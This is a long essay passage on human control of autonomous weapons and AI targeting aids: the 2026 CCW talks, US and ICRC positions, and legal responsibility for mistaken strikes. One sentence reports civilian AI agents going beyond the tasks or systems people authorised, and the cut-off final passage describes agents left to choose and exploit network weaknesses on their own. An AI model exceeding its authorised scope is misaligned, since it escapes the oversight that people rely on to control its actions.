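Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack. The demand had a tactical advantage over arguing only that robots cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, because better sensors could defeat that argument but would not remove the case for human control.

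Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They began with two situations they expected almost everyone to reject: a machine that uses force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, with no real awareness of what is happening. They thought real control needs predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to judge and intervene, and someone who answers for the result. The second situation could just as well describe an officer approving a ranked list of buildings, although diplomats have since applied the phrase almost entirely to autonomous weapons.

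The United States preferred to speak of judgement rather than control. In a 2018 paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. It also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intention better than manual control. A gunner has less control over the flight of a missile that homes in on a tank than over one steered by hand, but the homing missile may be less likely to hit a nearby house. This is a good objection to measuring control by how much of the work a person does by hand, but it does not settle what to measure instead.

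### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. On this theory, the process that leads to an action must be the person's own and must be able to respond to a good reason for acting differently. Someone washing their hands is in control if they would stop when the kitchen caught fire, but not if a compulsion would keep them washing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from a single mind to a system of people and devices, and set two conditions.

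One requirement, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this requirement would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different in a way that mattered.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understands what it can do and what its use may cause. That person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them to account for the outcome. An engineer who knows the software perfectly but believes that only other people are responsible for its use would not meet this condition.

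A device can meet both conditions without anyone steering it or approving its every movement. Nobody steers a lift, but its doors reopen when someone stands between them, and an engineer usually understands the mechanism and accepts responsibility for its safety. Conversely, a device may meet neither condition even when a person has to press the button. On this theory, checking whether there is a human "in the loop" is therefore not enough.

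The tracking condition depends on which reasons count as "relevant". A weapon that efficiently carries out a commander's order to massacre a village responds very well to that commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by requiring moral reasons. For attacks, IHL provides a minimum list of these, including whether the target is military and whether an enemy has surrendered. But designers, commanders and governments can have different legitimate reasons, and the two conditions do not settle whose come first. They also do not specify how many reasons a system must respond to. Requiring perfect tracking would rule out every army, because soldiers also miss some reasons.

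### Applying the conditions to a munition

The munition described earlier circles over 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes and attacks enemy radars. The commander has a reason to destroy the radars, which is to open a route for the air force, and a reason to spare the ten people sheltering in a farmhouse. The munition can respond only to its target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes to regulate to keep such weapons under human control. A radar beside the farmhouse and a radar in an empty field both fit a profile that consists only of a radar signal. The munition will also continue its search if the air force cancels the flight in the tenth minute.

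The commander can make up for this by choosing a place and time where the other reasons are unlikely to matter. If the search area excludes the farmhouse and contains no other civilians, the munition will do roughly what the commander would have done with full knowledge. Limits on area and duration help a crude sensor satisfy the tracking condition.

Suppose that civilians unexpectedly stop beside one of the radars in an area of this size once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance of this happening during a 30-minute search is about 5 per cent. During a six-hour search, it is about 45 per cent. If the six-hour search covers an area four times as large, with radars and civilians just as dense, the chance is about 91 per cent. The munition and its software are the same in all three cases. A commander who could reasonably anticipate the effects of the 30-minute search would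 largely be leaving the effects of the six-hour search of the larger area to chance.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both how the weapon works and their own responsibility for the attack. Whether a weapon meets this condition depends on the kind of target profile it uses. A commander can learn in an afternoon which radar frequencies trigger a munition and which civilian radars use similar ones. With an image classifier, the programmer might understand the software but never have thought of the attack as their own, while the commander accepts responsibility without understanding the software.

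### Applying the conditions to a recommended target

When a building is recommended as a target, the system includes the sensors, databases, software and staff as well as the officer who has to approve the strike. The officer's approval makes this case seem easier, but it doesn't show that the whole system satisfies the tracking condition. One test is whether the recommendation would have changed if the building's use had changed.

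Part of a military compound at Minab had become a school, but the recommendation did not change, because an analyst's note about the site never reached the main targeting database. The process failed to respond to the most important fact, and the final approval did not correct this. It is also doubtful that the outcome can be traced to a responsible person, because the staff and the software's maker could each regard checking the intelligence as the other's job, and possibly nobody understood what the process as a whole could miss.

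A headquarters could test for such failures before a war. It could add files on buildings known to have changed use to an exercise list, with evidence of the change available to any officer who looks for it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If officers reject 19 of 20 such files, their approval is a real check. If they pass most of them, they do not control the output, whatever the headquarters' directives require. This test measures control directly, unlike counting the people involved or the minutes they spend.

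### The American standard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a legal paper on target selection, Sari (2026) cites the 2023 version and notes that it defines an operator as a person, so a program cannot make the assessment that the directive reserves to the operator.

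The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires human approval of every strike, though people sometimes describe it in those ways. According to the 2018 American paper, the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances. On a warship facing twenty missiles, the operator may exercise that judgement by turning on the defensive system and watching it work.

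The directive's procedures demand more than that sentence suggests. Developers must test a system realistically and give it controls that trained operators can easily understand. The 2012 version required a system to finish its attacks within the time the commander intended, and the 2023 version adds a limit on area. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

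The flexible wording suits a department that uses torpedoes in the open sea and drones in cities, but it gives outsiders few firm standards to hold the department to. If two officials disagree about whether a six-hour search over a town allows appropriate judgement, the directive does not settle the question. It is also the policy of one government, which can rewrite it without asking Congress or other states.

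### The Red Cross's limits

Since 2021, the ICRC has wanted states to restrict the circumstances in which autonomous weapons are used. It would prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also confine them to situations without civilians, and require supervision by someone who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A commander who observes these limits has largely satisfied the tracking condition, because they reduce the number of surprises a sensor would have to respond to.

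In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore to their draft a rule that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers use it, but unlike a tank, it can return to civilian use and may be full of ordinary passengers by the time the weapon finds it. The rule would prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets, but a commander could still attack the bus with a weapon whose operator can see who is on board.

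The proposed ban on targeting people is more controversial. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Wood's example of the command centre counts against an absolute ban, since the drone that recognises uniforms would kill fewer civilians than the bomb. The ICRC could answer that a person should fly the drone, but the enemy may jam the signal, and the ban might then lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC has a much stronger case against a weapon that searches a district for anyone who resembles a fighter, because a small error rate can lead to many civilian deaths.

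### What states agreed in September 2026

In 2023, the 128 parties to the 1980 convention asked the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Group worked from a draft that its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

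"Context-appropriate" lets the human role vary, as "appropriate" does in the American directive. But the draft followed the term with measures close to the ICRC's. It said that states should have a person assess the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and make sure they can deactivate it in time.

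Several of these ideas met resistance at the last session, which began on 31 August 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), which is not an official record, the Chair deleted a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the remaining text as a basis for later work.

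On the Friday evening, the Chair proposed stopping the clock so that the delegations could keep working. They finished in the early hours of the next day and adopted the report by consensus under the date of 4 September. In a later United Nations transcript, the Chair lists the report's main parts: a description of the weapons, the prohibitions and restrictions that follow from IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

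Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation that human control and judgement are required. It also reports that, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Mexico had called some of these properties the foundation of meaningful human control during the talks, according to another United Nations transcript. The omissions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful, because IHL still prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. But a buyer who wants a supplier to explain how a classifier fails can no longer cite an agreed international text in support of that request.

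Word order may also matter. When the Chair, the United States and Türkiye spoke about the agreed paragraphs, they referred to "control and human judgment". In a statement from the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended that the text attach "human" to both words. If only the judgement has to be human, a government could argue that a timer or an automatic boundary supplies the control. France nevertheless told the preparatory meeting a week later that the report reaffirms human control over these systems. The governments accepted the same text but describe it differently, so the argument about what it requires will continue.

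France also named subjects that the report leaves open, including reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Updates and retraining make these subjects urgent. AI companies reported in 2026 that several civilian AI agents had gone beyond the tasks or systems people had authorised, so a clear instruction at the start does not guarantee that an agent will stay within it.

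The agreed description of an autonomous weapon is wider than some states wanted. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the Group had not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to be covered even while its crew uses the manual mode, because it can also fire without them. This avoids the problem of a crew changing a weapon's category by changing a setting.

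### Türkiye's reading

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the elements do not add to states' obligations or form the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as referring to duties that each state already has. This reading matters to Türkiye because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and so is not bound by that treaty's articles on precautions and weapons reviews except where they reflect customary law.

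Türkiye is right that the report creates no obligations. The Group had no mandate to write a treaty, and The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. Türkiye's point about constant direct control is also sound, since even the ICRC's limits would let a weapon operate for a time without anyone steering it.

But the claim that the wording adds nothing to existing law can support two opposite conclusions. If IHL already requires human judgement and control, the report restates a duty, and a state that ignores it is already breaking the law. If IHL does not require them, the report only recommends good practice. Türkiye did not specify in its statement which reading it meant. Lawyers who favour the stricter reading can cite the report as evidence of what 128 states considered necessary for compliance, but their opponents can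 cite the reservation in response.

### The dispute over a binding treaty

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had declared support for negotiating a treaty by the end of the September session. They included 70 parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. Those states did not necessarily support a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a political declaration. The Assembly decides by majority, whereas a single objection can block a decision under the convention, but the Assembly cannot impose a treaty on any state.

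Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules relatively soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference ended on Saturday with a compromise under which the Group will develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* quotes the conference's Swiss president as saying that states will decide at the end whether the instrument will be binding, non-binding or a mixture. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result significant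 and stressed that a binding text remained possible.

Supporters of a treaty worry about delay. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urges states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Once an army has trained its crews and bought its stocks, it has more to lose from a restriction. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that without common rules, each government will interpret existing law for itself, and the differences could undermine that law. Austria also doubted that further discussion would settle the open questions, and Panama suggested that the Group meet for no more than five days if it received a mandate like the old one.

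At the same preparatory meeting, Russia said that IHL already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form. India warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research, and noted that states face different security conditions. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, using specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice.

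These arguments depend partly on whether the existing rules are definite enough. IHL forbids a commander to launch a munition whose effects nobody can anticipate, but it does not specify how long the munition may search for a target. A treaty could forbid whole classes of use, such as attacks on objects that are only temporarily military, and an investigator could then establish a violation without reconstructing the commander's state of mind. But fixed limits can be badly chosen. A thirty-minute search limit might be too long above a market and needlessly short above an empty sea. This favours a treaty with a few firm prohibitions and a flexible standard for everything else, which is roughly the structure France and Switzerland support.

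Opponents could add that nobody can verify compliance with such a treaty, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires human approval before an attack. This is a weakness, but states have accepted other limits on warfare without inspections, including the ban on blinding lasers. A rule can still guide armies that intend to obey it, as well as their lawyers and suppliers.

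The dispute is also about where to negotiate. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned against holding them outside the convention, because the convention brings together states with different military capabilities. But the convention works by consensus, so the states that least want a treaty can block one. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officials think that states should be prepared to consider a separate process. States used one in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the Group will produce, but those three states would probably not join it either.

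### Decision support outside the texts

Even the strictest proposals in these talks would not have applied to the strike on Minab. The Tomahawk missiles flew to a location that people had approved, so they did not select their target in the sense the Group's description requires. The software that recommended the site did not fire any weapon. A state could accept all the agreed elements and the ICRC's additions and still let an officer approve a building as a target in a minute.

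The December draft addressed some of the relevant problems. It asked states to counter automation bias, provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in what a system can and cannot do, but only for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers slightly more, since its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator. But a database at headquarters that ranks buildings as targets for any available missile is still hard to fit into that category.

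States have discussed the wider use of military AI elsewhere. More than 50 states have endorsed a non-binding, American-led political declaration from 2023, which covers decision support and calls for training against automation bias. The General Assembly opened a separate discussion of AI in the military domain in 2024. During the Group's last session, two civil society organisations held a side event on military AI beyond weapons and on the "retreat from 'meaningful'" in discussions of human control, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

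The boundary between the two subjects could also weaken the rules on weapons themselves. The Chair distinguished a specific group of targets determined by personnel, such as a particular formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. "Any matching radar in this area" is such a class, so the munition is an autonomous weapon. A weapon that attacks only the formation seems to fall outside the description, because people chose what it would hit. But suppose software proposes a group of twenty vehicles, an officer approves the group in a minute, and a swarm of drones attacks them without further intervention. The Chair referred to targets that the personnel have "themselves determined". If a quick approval counts as determining them, an army could exempt its drones from the rules by using a decision aid to propose their targets.

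Much of the ICRC's approach could also apply to decision-support systems. A limit on the number of attacks would become a limit on how many recommendations one officer may approve in a shift. A maximum search time could become a maximum age for the evidence, after which staff would have to check the target again. The rules would need to cover any system whose output officers routinely use to decide what to attack, but not all the software in a headquarters.

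Such limits would require many officers. If each could approve ten targets a day, the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran would have needed at least 100 of them. An army could spread the work over the preceding months by reviewing fixed sites in advance, but it would still have to check shortly before each strike that nothing had changed. That later check, the one that could have saved the school, also takes time.

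## Who is responsible when a system errs

If a weapon or a targeting program is a tool, someone who used it, ordered its use, supplied it or built it is responsible for any wrong done with it. On this instrumental view, machines can take over work from people and someone will still have to answer for every wrong. Minab is a hard case for this view, because it was unclear whose job it was to check the intelligence. There are three main ways to hold someone responsible under the law, and an honest mistake may not meet the conditions of any of them.

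### Three legal routes

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Bérénice Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a claimant does not have to prove intent or fault unless the breached rule requires it, as the ban on genocide does. Armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct. A responsible state must stop the violation, give suitable guarantees against repetition and make reparation.

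Attributing an attack to a state is harder when the attackers belong to a militia that the state merely supports. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required proof that the state had directed or enforced the violations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted proof of overall control of the group. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) prefers the second test for military AI because opaque software makes a specific instruction extremely difficult to prove. This reasoning is good for militias, but neither test is needed for a state's own air force.

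Individuals can be criminally liable under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Its war crimes include intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack in the knowledge that the incidental civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". That threshold is higher than the "excessive" harm in Additional Protocol I, so an attack can violate IHL without being a crime under the Statute.

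Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who sincerely mistakes a clinic for an ammunition depot has not intentionally attacked a clinic, even if the officer was careless.

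Article 28 makes military commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control if the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must also have known, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers some careless commanders, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime, so a commander who supervises one badly is not liable under Article 28 for what it does.

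The Court also needs jurisdiction, which it normally has only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined, so the Court could examine the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto. National courts can also prosecute war crimes, but the state whose forces carried out the attack usually holds the evidence.

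### A clinic listed as an ammunition depot

Suppose an enemy army stored ammunition in a building until three years ago, when a clinic moved in. The attacking army's database still lists it as a depot. A targeting program gives the building a score of 0.93 and puts it on a list of 30 targets. An analyst validates the file in four minutes, a commander approves the whole list, and a missile kills 26 patients and staff.

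To convict the analyst of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that the analyst knew the building was not a military objective. The file described it as a depot, but a satellite image from the previous month, two clicks away, showed an ambulance and people queuing at the door. An analyst who looked at that image is in greater legal danger than one who did not. If the system's log shows that the analyst opened the image and enlarged the ambulance, a court might infer knowledge. If the analyst never opened it, the log is evidence of carelessness but also supports a claim of honest mistake.

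An analyst who only suspected that the building was a clinic falls between these cases. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 as requiring more. A national military court could still punish the analyst for neglect of duty.

Punishing an analyst for a targeting mistake might put the blame in the wrong place. The legal scholar Marta Bo draws on the concept of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. She also cites research on aviation accidents, which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. If headquarters allowed the analyst four minutes per file, punishment would leave the main cause of the mistake in place.

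Suppose a commander approves a list of 30 buildings as targets after an internal audit has reported that about one in ten of the database's buildings had passed into civilian use. The commander could be 90 per cent confident that any given building on the list is military. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 is civilian is about 96 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew that approving the list would, in the ordinary course of events, lead to an attack on a civilian building. The defence would reply that the commander believed each target to be military and did not know which was civilian.

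The defence would probably win. In a decision that Bo cites, the Court treated attacks on civilians as requiring direct intent, and the commander did not aim to hit a clinic. Article 28 would not help the prosecutor either, because the analyst's honest mistake was not a crime. This result is uncomfortable because the commander knew more about the overall risk than anyone else who handled the list. To use that knowledge, a prosecutor would need the audit report and proof that the commander had read it.

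The program's developer also made a choice that mattered, removing each record's date from the summary after users complained about a crowded screen. International criminal law covers company employees as well as soldiers, but under the Rome Statute someone who assists a war crime is liable only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it, and the developer's purpose was to tidy the screen. A prosecutor or claimant would also have to show that the missing date caused the deaths, even though the analyst and the commander acted afterwards and either could have checked. Bo suggests that courts would ask what the developer could have foreseen, but warns that this may be impossible to answer if nobody can explain the software's output.

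Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that IHL applies to states and does not directly require companies to consider its principles. The families could try to sue the company for a defective product. But the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that suppliers of military equipment are generally protected if they followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. A line in the manual telling users to check the date of every record might be enough to protect this company.

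The claim against the state is the strongest. Its soldiers carried out the attack, so attribution is easy, and nobody has to identify a guilty person. The claimant must still prove a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction, and the duty to verify requires only what is feasible. The phrase "without fault" can therefore mislead when applied to state responsibility, because a breach may still depend on whether people took enough care. Here the claimant could point to the image two clicks away. But the families would have to learn that the image existed, and they usually cannot sue a foreign state over a military attack, either in that state's courts or in their own.

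In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes that every system keep tamper-resistant records of its inputs and of the people responsible at each stage. Such records could show who removed the date, whether the analyst opened the image and when the commander received the audit. Internal investigators could use them immediately, but outsiders could use them only if the state released them.

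### Must the state's conduct be human?

Boutin sees a difficulty with attribution that does not arise in the clinic case. The law of state responsibility attributes the acts and omissions of human beings to a state. If an operator formally supervises a system but cannot really influence what it does, she thinks there may be no conduct by that operator to attribute. She therefore looks for attributable conduct in earlier decisions, such as a commander's decision to deploy a system or an official's decision to buy it without checking that it was reliable.

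*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) argues that military AI makes it harder to hold individuals responsible but poses no unique problem for state responsibility. In most attacks, the two positions lead to the same result, because a soldier launched the weapon or switched it on. The difference matters more when a lawyer traces a fault to a private developer. Because the developer is not an organ of the state, the lawyer needs a decision by someone who is, such as the official who accepted the software.

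Looking at earlier decisions is useful because, as Boutin argues, a state can be responsible before anyone has died if it fails to ensure during development or procurement that a system complies with the state's obligations. The duty to stop a violation and not repeat it also suits software well. Punishing one analyst would leave the other outdated records in the database, but a state that took this duty seriously would have to find and correct them.

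### Sparrow's argument

Everyone in the clinic case was mistaken, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an attack without a mistake. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

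Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the minimum respect owed to the enemy, and says that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers who could be responsible for the bombing.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they might have told the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

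The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will go astray. Sparrow thinks this comparison works as long as autonomy means only unpredictability. But armed forces want autonomous weapons because they expect them to choose targets well. If the weapon really makes that choice, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow considers it unfair to punish the commander for the result.

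The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which could be responsible only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to sympathy. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its circuits would not count unless it suffered in that way. A machine that did would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would achieve nothing. He compares weapons that choose their own actions but cannot be punished to child soldiers, who can make decisions but are not fully responsible for them. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

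This argument applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to other long-range weapons. Neither a munition that matches radar signals nor a program that ranks old database entries chooses anything in his sense. He did see a version of the problem in decision support, and asked whether we can still blame a fighter pilot who relies on a display that wrongly labels another aircraft as friend or foe. For the clinic, the answer depends on what the analyst and the commander could have checked, not on a theory of machine choice.

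### Someone chose to deploy it

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. When children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa killed people, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible, because they had armed the children and led them into the killing. Simpson and Müller also argue that a learner driver's partial competence does not excuse someone who gives them the keys to a car and lets them drive alone. They conclude that a robot's partial autonomy similarly does not excuse those who deploy it.

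Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* bases its answer on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. A general may be responsible for choosing a weapon unsuited to the area, and a captain for ignoring a warning about it. This approach fits the clinic case better than a search for one culprit, but it may divide responsibility so widely that nobody's share is large enough to bring any consequences.

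The officer controlled the decision to launch, which answers Sparrow's possible reply that the officer is still blamed for something the officer did not control. The more unpredictable the weapon, the harder that decision is to justify, so unpredictability counts against the officer. This is a persuasive account of moral responsibility, but it does not show that a court could convict. Kony intended his fighters to kill civilians, whereas an officer who deploys a poorly tested weapon has usually taken a risk, and Article 30 requires more than risk-taking.

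A general could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. This would meet Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the general would have accepted responsibility voluntarily. The agreement could justify dismissing the general or help the families obtain compensation, but it could not support a conviction for a war crime, because criminal courts punish people for what they themselves did and knew.

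### Lawful errors without a guilty author

Even if someone is always responsible, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller explain the difference with the "tolerance level" of an engineered system, meaning how reliable it has to be. An engineer might build a bridge to withstand all but a once-in-300-years flood. If such a flood destroys the bridge, the engineer has done nothing wrong, because making it stronger would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere. They also discuss a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. If regulators accept one case in 1,000, the company is still responsible when a patient hallucinates, but it is to blame only if the drug exceeds that rate.

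A government could set a similar limit for targeting, such as one misidentified building in every 200 strikes. The clinic alone would not show whether the system had met that limit, but twelve such buildings in 200 strikes would show that it had not. However, such a limit excuses only failures that nobody could have prevented with reasonable effort, and checking the date of a record takes little effort. The comparison with the malaria drug is also limited because patients take the drug for their own benefit and can refuse it, while the patients in the clinic gained nothing from the attacking army's software and had no say in the limit. Simpson and Müller recognise that the main question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate the weapons' design and manufacture.

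Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, points out that soldiers' mistakes often go unpunished too. A soldier who attacks a bus, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. According to Bo's reply to him, Heller thinks autonomous weapons raise a special concern only if they leave a larger gap in accountability than human soldiers do. He expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets, which would make the gap smaller.

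The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports Heller's comparison. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid 4.5 million dollars to the families and the injured without accepting legal liability. Nobody stood trial for a war crime. So if nobody were guilty in the clinic case, that would not by itself show that AI had created a new problem.

Bo accepts that this gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She adds that its size with and without AI is hard to compare, because armed forces publish few figures on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors compound each other. An outdated record, a screen without dates and a hurried analyst produced the mistake together, so it makes little sense to count it as either a human error or a machine error.

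Bo also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person who estimated the casualties thinks the commander demanded a figure, the commander trusted the estimate, and both can also blame any software they used.

According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system when she wrote. She expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision, and to accept awareness of a serious risk in place of direct intent. That change would allow prosecutors to charge the commander with the audit report. It would also put soldiers at risk of prison for decisions made under fire, which is one reason states might resist it. A court could limit that risk by requiring proof that the accused knew of a specific defect and had time to deal with it.

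### Reasonable reliance

To judge whether someone took an unacceptable risk, an investigator needs a standard for how far a person may trust a system. In her thesis, Klonowska proposes "reasonable reliance", under which commanders should actively question a system and understand whether relying on it is reasonable in the particular situation. She regards managing the system's uncertainties as part of a commander's job. She assumes that nobody can verify every output, so her standard covers what a commander finds out about the system beforehand as well as how the commander treats each recommendation.

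Her interview with the University of Amsterdam suggests that a commander should ask whether the system has been properly tested and whether its developers designed it for this task. A program built to detect vehicles may have been repurposed to predict who belongs to an armed group. The commander should also know the conditions in which the system fails, such as rain. Because engineers keep retraining models after approval, the commander needs to ask what has changed since the last test.

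In the clinic case, the most useful question the commander could have asked was how old the records were. Given an honest answer, the commander would have found the audit and ordered new images of all 30 buildings before approving the list. If nobody could say, the commander could still have used the program to decide where to send drones, but could not reasonably have relied on it to confirm a target. How much trust is reasonable therefore depends on what the commander uses the output for.

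The standard would make it easier to show that a state had failed to take feasible precautions, since an investigator could ask to see the commander's questions and the answers. It would not make unreasonable reliance a war crime, because carelessness is not intent. A headquarters could reduce the standard to a form that officers sign without reading. The form would be more useful if someone other than the supplier answered the questions and the commander had to say what would change after a bad answer.

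Klonowska also told the Asser Institute that keeping people involved in the decision, as decision-support systems do, does not automatically bring more accountability. In the case of the clinic, for example, several people took part in the decision, but each had a plausible reason to think the building was a depot.

### Civilians who launch autonomous systems

The same missing human decision also causes problems for the IHL rules on whom an enemy may attack. Under the ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities, civilians lose their protection only if, among other things, their act causes harm directly. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that this test assumes human decisions all along the causal chain.

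An act can meet the test either by causing the harm in one causal step, as when someone fires a gun, or by forming an integral part of a concrete and coordinated military operation that causes the harm. In a drone strike, the test covers both the person who marks the target with a laser and the one who fires the missile. Financing a war or producing weapons does not meet the test, even if nobody could fight without the money or weapons.

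Saito and colleagues apply the test to civilian hackers. One uses a language model to draft an attack program, then edits and runs it. Another approves each step that an AI agent proposes. Both meet the test because a person makes the decisions that cause harm. A third tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics company, and takes no further part. Over the next hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the code and decide when to attack.

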